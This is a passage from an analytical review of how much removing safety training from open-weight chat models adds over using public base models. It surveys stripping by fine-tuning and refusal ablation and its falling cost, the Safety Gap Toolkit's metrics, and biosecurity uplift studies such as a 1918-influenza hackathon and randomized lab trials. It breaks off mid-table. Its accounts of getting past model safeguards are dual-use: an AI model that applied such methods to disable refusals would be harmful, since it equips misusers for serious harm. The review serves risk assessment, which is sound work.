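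Wang and colleagues' five base models all date from 2023. Newer base models that were trained on instructions during midtraining should need less help to follow a request. Chat models have also improved, especially at reasoning and using tools. The results therefore don't show whether the gap between base and chat models has since grown or shrunk.

### What light tuning adds to a base model

In-context examples have to be included in every prompt, but tuning the base model removes that need. To test how much of instruction following a model has to learn from such tuning, An and colleagues used response tuning, which trains the model on answers without the requests that led to them. The model can learn from this what an assistant's answer looks like, but not how an answer depends on a request. If it then answers new requests sensibly, it must have learned that connection during pretraining.

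The team trained two versions of each base model on each of three public instruction datasets, which had 1,000, 15,000 and 52,000 examples. One version was trained on requests and answers (instruction tuning), and the other on answers alone (response tuning). Three students rated between 1% and 14% of the answers unacceptable after instruction tuning and between 2% and 18% after response tuning, compared with 94% or more before any tuning. In a further test, training Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 news passages that GPT-4o had rewritten in a friendly, conversational tone was enough to make it answer a wide range of requests appropriately.

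The researchers got a similar result without training. They deleted the requests from the examples in the URIAL prompt, leaving only the answers, and two base models scored about as well as with the full prompt. So pretraining seems to have taught these models most of what they need to understand a request. This supports the view that stripping a chat model adds little when its base model is public, at least for everyday tasks.

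Training on requests and answers together still made the model follow requests more precisely than training on answers alone. An and colleagues also used a test that splits each request into separate requirements and counts how many the answer meets. The untuned Llama 3.1 8B met 36%, the response-tuned version 69% and the instruction-tuned version 77%. In one case, the response-tuned model wrote suitable exam questions but put the keywords in the wrong place and separated them with the wrong punctuation. Similar slips could cause a procedure to fail if order and quantity matter.

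Light tuning also lowered test scores. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 59.9 across six tests of knowledge, common sense and reasoning before instruction tuning, and between 55.5 and 57.3 afterwards, depending on the tuning dataset. The drop was sometimes large. Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 40.3 to between 22.1 and 33.9. The tuning datasets were small and simple, and a careful third party could do better. But someone who tunes a base model this way gets an assistant that understands requests but lacks the developer's further training in mathematics or code.

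### Helpfulness without refusals

An and colleagues mostly measured answers to harmless requests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues tested whether base models tuned only to be helpful would carry out harmful ones. They trained the first LLaMA on 20,000 general instructions and wrote 100 malicious instructions to test it. They read the first 50 answers and judged 44 unsafe.

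The model's apparent opinions had little effect on whether it followed harmful requests. It usually gave a safe answer when the researchers asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it still produced unsafe text when they told it to argue for the same claim. The team concluded that better instruction following makes a model easier to misuse unless developers also train it to refuse harmful requests.

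Adding 500 to 1,000 examples of safe answers to the 20,000 general training examples made the model's answers considerably less harmful without lowering its scores on ordinary tests. With 2,000, the model was overly cautious on more than half of a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous. A third party can therefore decide whether its tuned model refuses harmful requests by including or leaving out a fairly small number of safety examples.

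Leaving refusal examples out of instruction tuning doesn't remove every refusal. An and colleagues tuned base models without them and tested the models on four sets of unsafe requests. The models still refused 13% to 41% of the requests on average, depending on the model and the dataset. Some of these refusals probably came from pretraining, since plain base models also refuse at times. Others may have come from the tuning data. GPT-4 wrote the answers in one of the tuning datasets, and Bianchi and colleagues point out that models trained on conversations with ChatGPT pick up some of its refusals.

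The two papers' results are reasonably consistent. If 44 of 50 answers were unsafe, at most 12% were refusals, which is close to the bottom of An and colleagues' range. Both papers used small models, though, and an unsafe answer isn't necessarily useful. ChatGPT rated the answers of the LLaMA model without safety examples above those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, only 30% of the time.

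### Cost and skill compared with stripping

Someone who can tune a base model can usually strip a chat model too, because both tasks use the same tools. Lermen et al., Bianchi et al. and An et al. all used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. This takes far less memory and computing power than training the whole model.

Lermen and colleagues stripped the chat versions of Llama 2 using one graphics processor and less than $200, including the cost of making the training data. The original 70-billion-parameter chat model refused 95% of their own set of 783 harmful requests, while the stripped one refused 0.6%. On a public test set, the stripped model refused about 1% of requests. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on a test of common sense.

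These scores show that stripping did little damage to the model's knowledge. They are weaker evidence that the model kept the rest of its chat training, since base models also do well on multiple-choice tests. An assessor comparing the stripped model with a tuned base model would also want to know whether it still wrote clear, complete answers that did what the user asked.

Gade and colleagues looked at this more directly. They stripped the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, also for less than $200, and called the result BadLlama. To show how cheap this was, they compared it with the roughly $550,000 of computing time Meta had needed to pretrain the model. But Meta had also published the base model, so a misuser could avoid the safety training without paying for pretraining. The relevant comparison is with the cost of tuning that base model, but Gade and colleagues don't use it as a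 baseline.

The BadLlama paper compares its model with *WizardLM-uncensored*, which another developer built from Llama 2 13B. The model card, *WizardLM 1.0 Uncensored Llama2 13b*, describes it as a retraining of an earlier assistant on data filtered to reduce refusals. It was probably a tuned base model. If so, this is the closest test so far of what stripping a chat model adds over tuning a base model. On a public set of 520 harmful requests, BadLlama refused 2.1%, the uncensored model 13.3% and the original chat model 99.0%.

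On the team's own requests, which covered seven kinds of misuse, the uncensored model followed between 60% and 80% in each category. BadLlama followed about 99.5% in most categories and 90% for hate speech. Human evaluators judged refusals without knowing which model had written each answer. One evaluator also rated the answers' usefulness, and BadLlama scored higher in every category. Refusals were rated completely unhelpful, so the difference in usefulness partly reflects the difference in refusals. The gap might have been smaller if the uncensored model's developer had filtered the training data more thoroughly.

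This result favors the stripped chat model, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the base model did better. In both cases, the researchers' own model or prompt beat an existing method or model. When models are this similar, the effort put into each set-up can easily decide the outcome. In a fair test, one team would spend equal time preparing a base model prompted with examples, a tuned base model and a stripped chat model.

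The reported figures for the three approaches are easier to compare side by side:

| Approach | Reported effort | Harmful requests | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with in-context examples | Someone writes or copies a prompt, and no training is needed | Relevance of 4.2 out of 5 for Llama 2 70B | Much fuller answers than when asked directly |
| Tuned base model | Training on 1,000 to 52,000 public examples | 13% to 41% refused in An and colleagues' tests | Much better at following requests, somewhat worse on ability tests |
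| Stripped chat model | Less than $200 in 2023 | About 1% refused by Llama 2 70B, 2% by BadLlama | Ability scores almost unchanged |

Stripping has since become much cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that standard fine-tuning removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B for less than $0.50 and from Llama 3 70B for less than $2.50. The larger model took 45 minutes on one GPU, and a newer method cut that to 30 minutes. At these prices, cost hardly affects the choice between stripping a chat model and fine-tuning a base model.

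Skill matters somewhat more, but only for the first person to do the work. Anyone can copy a prompt or download a tuned base model. *Badllama 3* notes that the changes that strip a Llama model fit in a file under 100 megabytes, which others can add to their own copy of the model. A novice doesn't need to know how to train a model if someone else has published the result. For that novice, the uplift from stripping depends mostly on how much better the stripped model answers than the tuned base models already available.

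## How the difference in uplift is measured

Researchers use benchmarks and human studies to compare how much models help a misuser. Benchmarks test every model on the same questions, so they are cheap to run and easy to repeat. In human studies, volunteers attempt a task with different kinds of help, and researchers record how far they get. These studies come closer to measuring uplift, but they are slow and expensive. The best-known benchmarks and human studies leave out pretrained base models, so their results don't directly show how much more uplift stripped chat models provide than base models.

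### Multiplying accuracy by compliance

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, has published software that strips a chat model and tests it before and after. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to answer harmful requests with accurate instructions that a person could act on. The safety gap is the difference in this capability between the stripped model and the released chat model.

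Ideally, a tester would ask realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They multiply two simpler measurements instead:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on a hazardous-knowledge test × compliance rate

The accuracy measure is WMDP, the multiple-choice test whose biology questions O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models. The full test has nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The software looks up the probability that the model assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the first token of its response, and takes the most probable letter as the answer. This produces an answer even from a model that would have refused, so the test measures the model's knowledge separately from its willingness to answer.

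To measure compliance, the team needed requests that a chat model would normally refuse. Existing test sets mostly cover ordinary crime, so they had a language model generate new questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They then used a safety classifier to discard the harmless ones, which left 283 biological, 312 chemical and 516 cyber questions. Each tested model writes a full response, and the team uses an automated grader, StrongREJECT, to determine whether the model complied. They deliberately left answers out of the dataset, so this step doesn't check whether a response is correct.

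The software strips models either by fine-tuning them on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by refusal ablation, which finds the refusal direction in a model's activations and changes the weights so that the model can no longer write to it. A third set of experiments used harmless training data to test whether someone adapting a chat model for ordinary purposes might strip it by accident. This seems possible, since Llama 3.1 8B complied with 86% of the biological requests after training on 1,000 harmless examples, even though many of those examples were refusals.

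### Results for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5

Dombrowski and colleagues tested chat models from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The table gives their biology results, with capability scores calculated from the rounded rates they report. They ablated refusals in all the stripped models in the table except the largest Llama, which was too big for that method on their hardware, so they fine-tuned it on the 51 harmful examples instead.

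| Chat model | Accuracy when stripped | Compliance, released | Compliance, stripped | Capability, released | Capability, stripped | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
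| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.81 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Stripping hardly changed what the models knew. Every accuracy score in the table is within two points of the released model's. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the developers' safety training mainly suppresses compliance and leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. They also conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger.

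Among models with ablated refusals, the capability score rises with size in both families, but the gap between the stripped and released versions does not always rise with it. The gap is smaller for Llama 3.3 70B than for Llama 3.1 8B, because the 70B model as released already complied with 18% of the biological requests. The 70B model also has the smaller gap after fine-tuning on harmful examples, at 0.49, compared with 0.53 for the 8B model and 0.65 for the 405B.

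The Qwen results show why the safety gap can be confusing. The gap grows by 0.55 between the 1.5B and the 72B model. About 0.23 of this comes from the stripped models' greater capability, and about 0.33 comes from the released models, because Alibaba's larger chat models refuse far more than its small ones. A developer could therefore shrink its safety gap by training its chat model to refuse less, without making the stripped version less dangerous. Fine-tuning the smallest Qwen on harmful examples even produced a negative gap, because the released model already complied with 74% of the biological requests and the training made it both less compliant and less accurate.

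### Replacing the chat model with a base model

The safety gap compares a stripped model with the refusing chat model it came from, which is the right comparison for judging whether the refusals offer any protection. But where the base model is public, a misuser could use it instead, so the stripped model should be compared with the base model to judge what stripping adds.

Dombrowski and colleagues didn't test that alternative. A column in their results is headed "Base Model", but every entry in it is an instruction-tuned chat model. In a post introducing the software, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the team says it is built for models that use a chat format and may need to be adapted for base models.

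A rough calculation shows how much the baseline matters. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests. If it knows as much biology as the chat version, which scored 0.73, and every response other than a refusal counts as compliance, its capability score would be 0.73 × 0.79, or about 0.58. The stripped chat model scores 0.73, so its advantage would be about 0.15 over the base model, compared with 0.73 over the released chat model. The refusal rates come from different sets of requests, so the exact figure means little, but most of the safety gap would disappear if it were measured against the base model.

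This result is weaker evidence that stripping adds little than it looks, because the calculation assumes that a base model has given a useful answer whenever it doesn't refuse. Base models often repeat the question or wander off the subject, and neither factor in the formula captures this.

### Why the formula flatters base models

A multiple-choice question already contains the correct answer, so to score a point a model only has to give the right letter a higher probability than the three wrong ones. A base model may therefore get a high score even if it is bad at recalling facts unprompted, putting the steps of a procedure in order, or stopping when it has finished.

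Some of the score may not reflect knowledge. Given O'Brien and colleagues' finding about the original WMDP biology questions, a program that always chose the longest answer and never refused would have an effective dangerous capability of 0.46. That is higher than the stripped Llama 3.2 1B's score, even though the program couldn't write anything about biology.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's scores on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The base model averaged 73.7% and the finished one 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that the later training had not substantially altered the model's underlying ability. This supports the view that the knowledge comes from pretraining. But Ouyang and colleagues' contractors strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3, which suggests that written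 answers can become much more useful while exam averages stay level.

The toolkit's own quality test shows that accuracy can also miss a loss of quality in stripped chat models. Dombrowski and colleagues asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate the replies. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 51 harmful examples, its biology accuracy stayed at 0.73 but its quality rating fell from 0.93 to 0.70. Refusal ablation left the rating almost unchanged at 0.92. Fine-tuning typically lowered the Llama models' quality ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in the larger models. The researchers report quality separately and don't include it in the capability formula. If accuracy can miss a drop of 23 points between two versions of a chat model, it can also miss a larger difference between a chat model and a base model.

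To compute a compliance rate, StrongREJECT classifies each response as compliance or refusal, but a base model may answer a question with three more questions, which is neither. Its compliance rate then depends on how the grader treats such text. Someone adapting the toolkit would need to count irrelevant responses separately from refusals and give the base model a suitable prompt, with in-context examples and no unfamiliar chat markers.

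Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on the harmless ones in WMDP. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the formula overestimates models' capability if they are worse at the dangerous ones. In their introductory post, they instead measured compliance with the WMDP chemistry questions that a safety classifier had flagged as dangerous, after rewording them as open questions. This makes the compliance questions more similar in subject to the accuracy questions, but it still doesn't check whether the written answers are accurate.

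### An example with a third factor

One way to repair the formula is to add a factor for usability, meaning the share of answers that a person could act on, among those where the model knows the facts and attempts a reply:

useful answers = accuracy × compliance × usability

The following numbers are invented, but they show how much could depend on the missing factor.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Two-factor score | Usability | Three-factor score |
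|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, asked directly | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Base model with in-context examples | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Tuned base model | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Stripped chat model | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

On the two-factor score, the stripped model does less than 25% better than the base model asked directly, and on the three-factor score it does about four times as well. However, asking directly is the weakest way to use a base model. The stripped model produces about 1.4 times as many useful answers as the tuned base model.

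If all four models' answers were equally usable, the usability factor would cancel out and the original two-factor score would give the right ratios. So anyone who uses that score to compare a stripped model with a base model is assuming that the two models' answers are equally usable. This may be roughly true for two stripped versions of the same chat model, but it is the point in dispute when comparing a chat model with a base model.

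To measure usability, someone has to judge open-ended answers, as Wang and colleagues tried to do by scoring depth and detail. But one number per model isn't enough, because usability depends on the user. A virologist may be able to use a protocol fragment that means nothing to a novice. A patient user can also draw many answers and keep the best, which is the situation pass@k describes. At some point it is simpler to give people the models and see what they can do.

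### The 2023 hackathon

An early attempt to measure this uplift appeared a few months after Meta released Llama 2. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, describe a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 17 participants. They ranged from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, none of whom specialized in virology. Participants pretended to be bioterrorists and tried to find out how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because it killed tens of millions of people but would probably not spread today, since exposure to its modern descendants has left most people with some immunity.

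Each participant typed requests into two versions of Llama 2 70B side by side, a "Base" version and a "Spicy" version without refusals. They had to make their malicious purpose obvious, on the reasoning that a 2023 chat model would refuse an openly malicious request just as a better-protected future model might refuse a disguised one. Participants could also search the web for papers the models mentioned.

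The Base model almost always refused. The Spicy model nearly always tried to help, though it often mentioned ethics and the law first. The researchers compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information needed for several possible routes to the virus. Nobody obtained everything needed for any route in the one to three hours available, although one person came very close. Several learned that the project would be feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. All but one participant reported that the Spicy model was much more helpful.

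Whenever participants had missed an important piece of information, the researchers questioned the Spicy model themselves and obtained it every time. They report that the model could take a user through the most accessible route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognize and ignore its mistakes. That condition is demanding. The participants lost considerable time to invented references and false statements, whereas the researchers already knew what a correct answer looked like. Their test is therefore better evidence of what information the model contained than of how much it could help a novice.

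The design also makes it hard to attribute a participant's progress to either model. Every participant used both models, could use either one's answers to form the next question, and had web access. Only 11 of the 17 participants closely followed the instruction to make openly malicious requests. The evidence that the Spicy model helped more comes from chat logs and participants' opinions, not from a comparison of groups with different tools.

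### What the "Base" and "Spicy" models were

Gopal and colleagues did not test a pretrained model. Their "Base" model was Meta's chat version of Llama 2 with its refusal training intact, as they explain in their description of the models, but elsewhere they call it the base model or even the base foundation model. The Decoder's *Open source language models could simplify bioterrorism study finds* repeats the label, describing "the publicly available base version of Meta with built-in safeguards". A reader could easily conclude from these labels that the study had tested a pretrained model and found that it refused.

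The origin of the Spicy model is less clear. Gopal and colleagues started from Spicyboros, a public "uncensored" model by the developer Jon Durbin, and trained it further on virology papers. They describe it as tuned to ignore the safety training that Llama 2's creators had given it, which suggests a stripped chat model. Durbin's model card, reproduced by TheBloke in *Spicyboros 70B 2.2*, says that the model was built on Llama 2 and that the data included "de-alignment" examples, but it doesn't specify which Llama 2 weights Durbin used.

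The training command that jondurbin published for the 7-billion-parameter version is more informative. It starts from a folder called "llama-2-7b-hf", the usual name for Meta's pretrained weights in the format most researchers use, whereas the chat weights have "chat" in their name. Durbin trained the small version on the same instruction dataset that the card lists for the 70B model, so he probably started the large one from pretrained weights too. The card lists about 43,000 examples in total, including general instructions, coding, trivia and role-play, and GPT-4 wrote most of them. Data like this is typically used to turn a base model into an assistant, and it is far more than anyone needs to remove refusals from a chat model.

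If so, the Spicy model was a tuned base model, and the hackathon compared it with a refusing chat model, not a stripped one. Participants' preference for the Spicy model shows that a model that answers is more useful to a bioterrorist than one that refuses, but not whether a stripped version of Meta's own chat model would have helped participants more.

The choice of starting model also affects what the study implies for policy. Gopal and colleagues conclude that releasing the weights of advanced models will spread dangerous capabilities "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models are. But someone who starts from the pretrained weights doesn't have to get past the chat model's safeguards, however robust they are, so the experiment is probably better evidence about the risk of publishing a base model than about the ease of stripping a chat model. Lermen and colleagues showed separately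 that stripping Llama 2's chat version was cheap, so the conclusion holds for that model either way. It might not hold for a developer who found durable refusal training and published only the chat model.

Further training the hackathon's Spicy model on virology papers cost about $20 and did not noticeably improve its accuracy or capabilities. This is only a small piece of evidence about whether such training adds knowledge, since a larger or better-chosen dataset might have done more.

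### The missing internet-only group

Critics of the hackathon mostly objected that no group of participants had worked with the web alone, so the study couldn't show whether the Spicy model had helped them do anything they couldn't have done with a search engine. The essay *Propaganda or Science* made a similar complaint about the evidence in a policy paper that argued against open models. It found that, apart from statements by Anthropic, the paper's evidence about biological risk came from a single experiment without a control group.

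Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information is already available online and in print. They agree that it is, and say they are not claiming that language models provide anything otherwise unattainable. They argue that models make it quicker to judge whether an idea is feasible, because they explain difficult subjects simply and spare the user from searching through many pages. People use chat models every day for information they could have looked up, because it is easier, and how easy something is affects whether people attempt it.

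That is a reasonable argument, but it concerns an effect the study didn't measure. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the time saved by clear explanations outweighed the time lost to false ones. One of the researchers later agreed in an online discussion that a web-search group would have made the work substantially more rigorous. The researcher also agreed that the study doesn't show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts, and said the main concern was future models.

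jefftk (2023), in *Public Weights?*, a personal post by a colleague of several of the researchers, separates two claims that the study had run together. One is that anyone can remove the safeguards of a model whose weights are public, which he thinks the study demonstrates well. The other is that a model without safeguards already helps people obtain the key information for causing a pandemic. To test this he wanted a follow-up with a group that had no language model. His own guess was that such a group would do quite a bit worse, but a prediction market on the question put the chance at only 17%.

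Even that follow-up would estimate only the Spicy model's uplift compared with internet access. To measure what a stripped chat model adds when the base model is public, a study would also need a group that uses the base model.

### Studies that did compare models with the internet

RAND, an American research institute, ran an exercise in which teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. According to reactions quoted in a forum discussion, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, one model seemed to save time but often refused, and was mostly less helpful than published papers or the internet. The other was slightly more willing to answer but sometimes wrong, so teams spent longer checking facts.

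A contributor to that discussion pointed out that both models still had their safeguards, so the result may not apply to an open model whose safeguards have been removed. RAND added a team skilled at getting around refusals, and it produced the highest-scoring plan of all 15 teams. But after studying the chat logs and consulting the team's members, RAND concluded that this skill had not influenced the result, and mainly credited the team's careful reading of the academic literature.

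A written plan may still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices did practical laboratory work. One group could use language models and the other only the internet. Together, the tasks simulated the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. In the language model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

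Four of 77 people succeeded with a model and five of 76 without one, a difference far too small to show that the models lowered the success rate. A rough 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial can't rule out that the models nearly doubled the success rate. On the separate tasks, the group with language models did somewhat better in four out of five. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, though this difference could also be due to chance. The trial's pooled estimate was that the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

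The trial gives good reason not to infer uplift directly from benchmark scores. Models that did well on biology tests produced no clear increase in the number of novices who finished the work. The novices may have lacked practical skills that written answers can't supply, or they may not have known what to ask. In either case, a difference of a few points between two models on WMDP might make no measurable difference to someone working in a laboratory. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

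The three studies used these comparisons:

| Study | Participants | Help under test | Comparison | Outcome | Pretrained base model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | 17 people, mixed expertise | Uncensored Llama 2 70B, probably a tuned base model | The refusing chat model, used by the same people | Information gathered in one to three hours | No |
| RAND | 15 teams | Chat models with safeguards, plus the internet | The internet alone | Rated viability of a plan | No |
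| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Language models from mid-2025 | The internet alone | Completed laboratory tasks | No |

### What a trial with a base model would need

None of the three can show how much a person gains by switching from a base model to a stripped chat model. A trial to measure this would give everyone internet access and randomly assign them to no model, a base model with a well-prepared prompt, a tuned base model or a stripped chat model. Researchers would have to decide how much practice to give the people with the base model, since a novice's first hour with one is a poor guide to what they could do after a week.

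Such a trial might not need a stripped model. Researchers usually replace the dangerous task with a harmless one that requires similar skills, and an ordinary chat model will help with most harmless tasks. If it rarely refuses, it can stand in for its stripped version, especially as refusal ablation seems to leave answer quality almost unchanged. This would avoid giving volunteers an uncensored model. Researchers would have to check that the chat model didn't refuse or water down its answers on sensitive parts of the task.

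Sample size is a bigger obstacle. When only about one novice in 20 completes a task, a trial needs about 430 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. A trial with four groups would need more than 1,700 people, over ten times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. The difference between a tuned base model and a stripped chat model could well be smaller than a doubling, and detecting it would then take even more people. Researchers could reduce the numbers by recording how many steps each person completes, or by choosing tasks that more people can finish, but either change would move the trial further from the harm they want to know about.

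## Reliability and repeated attempts

People given a base model in such a trial could ask it for more than one answer. A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it computes, so the same request can produce a different answer each time. A base model's answers vary more than a chat model's. It may solve a problem in one attempt out of ten and write something useless in the other nine. Post-training makes good answers more frequent, and a stripped chat model keeps most of that reliability. Someone with only the base model has to ask repeatedly and choose among the answers, which is much easier for some users than for others.

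### The chance of at least one correct answer

Researchers describe this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the attempts are independent and each is correct with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct (p = 0.1), twenty attempts include at least one correct answer about 88% of the time, since 0.9^20 is about 0.12. A user who can recognize the correct answer therefore succeeds about 88% of the time, but one who has to pick at random succeeds only 10% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

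Researchers score a whole test by averaging pass@k over its problems. In an example from *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025), one model solves every problem half the time, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% with one attempt, but with ten attempts the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. The debate over reinforcement learning is largely about whether base models resemble the first model and their trained versions the second.

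### Tasks with and without a cheap check

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) splits success with repeated attempts into coverage (whether any of the answers is correct) and precision (whether the user can identify a correct one). A DeepSeek chat model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250. The software's own tests showed which fixes worked, so the higher coverage was directly useful.

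On mathematics problems without such a check, coverage for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model rose from 82.9% to 98.4% as the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000. But when the researchers tried to pick the right answer automatically, by majority vote or with a reward model, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Voting fails when a model makes the same mistake more often than it answers correctly. If 10% of the answers are correct and 30% share one error, a larger sample makes the error more likely to win. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes this as a ceiling set by the model's most common answer, and points out that few fields have a sound automatic check. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, whereas twenty pages of advice on a laboratory procedure will all differ in some way.

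If a program crashes, the user learns within seconds that it is wrong and has lost almost nothing. A laboratory procedure may take days and use up scarce materials, and a failure may not show which step was wrong. An expert can reject many bad procedures by reading them, but a novice can't.

Even experts make mistakes when they check answers, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains why the kind of mistake matters. A user whose checker sometimes rejects correct answers can draw more answers until one passes. More sampling doesn't help when the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, because those keep passing at the same rate.

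As an invented example, suppose an expert and a novice both accept 90% of the correct answers they read, but the expert accepts 5% of the wrong ones and the novice accepts 60%. Each keeps asking until an answer looks right.

| Model | Correct on one attempt | Expert ends up with a correct answer | Novice ends up with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 67% | 14% |
| Stripped chat model | 50% | 95% | 60% |

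The stripped model makes the expert about 1.4 times as likely to succeed and the novice about four times as likely. This supports the view that stripping matters most for novices, at least in tasks with no easy way to check the result. The difference should be much smaller for spam or insults, because nearly anyone can tell whether the text is good enough.

### Base models catch up on mathematics

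*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that base models have abilities they rarely show. The study compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. For mathematics, it used the base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen model specialized in mathematics. The six test sets ranged from school problems (GSM8K) to the American competition AIME. Both versions of each model received the same prompt without in-context examples, which usually improve base models' answers.

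The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained version solved.

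The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it at several stages, on held-out problems from Omni-MATH and on MATH500, another collection of competition problems. The scores are percentages:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
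| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training more than doubled the chance of solving an Omni-MATH problem at the first attempt, but it gradually reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. The losses were small at first. After 150 steps, the trained model was still slightly ahead on MATH500 even with 256 attempts. Three of the five other training algorithms tested produced models that matched or slightly beat the base model on Omni-MATH. Whether base models overtake trained ones therefore depends on the amount and type of training, but the evidence that they catch up is much stronger.

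*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses. On problems that the base model rarely solves, training may settle on a common wrong approach before it has sampled a correct one, which then makes the correct approach even rarer.

Yue and colleagues report the same pattern for programming, but those experiments started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model and a model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, not from base models. In one published range of programming problems, the starting model solved 23. After further training it solved 20, including one it had missed before. The results suggest that reinforcement learning on code mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, but they don't show that a base model can match a chat model at programming.

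Newer models show a similar pattern in mathematics. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models on 120 AIME problems. With one attempt per problem, the 4-billion-parameter base model solved 10.3%, and the version they had trained with reinforcement learning solved 19.8%. The base model solved 20.8% with four attempts, slightly more than the trained version solved with one. With 256 attempts each, the two were nearly equal, at 61.6% and 61.4%.

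Four attempts are very cheap, but the user still has to know which of the four is right. In a separate run with 16 attempts, the scores with and without that knowledge were as follows, with the voting column averaged from the yearly figures:

| Qwen3-4B, 120 AIME problems | One attempt | Majority vote over 16 | Any of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 16.7% | 30.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.3% | 25.8% | 40.0% |

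With voting, the base model does almost as well as the trained model does in a single attempt. Someone who could check every answer would do much better, reaching 30%.

### Lucky answers and unreliable ones

Several replies to Yue and colleagues argue that pass@k overstates what base models can do when k is large. Dragoi and colleagues used a set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the starting model solved every one. Blind guessing among 30 answers would find the right one within 100 attempts about 97% of the time, so the perfect score is little evidence that the model could work out the answers.

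They propose to measure instead the share of problems that a model solves in at least a given fraction of its attempts. The results below are averages over five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems:

| Model | Correct on one attempt | Problems solved at least 20% of the time | Problems solved at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
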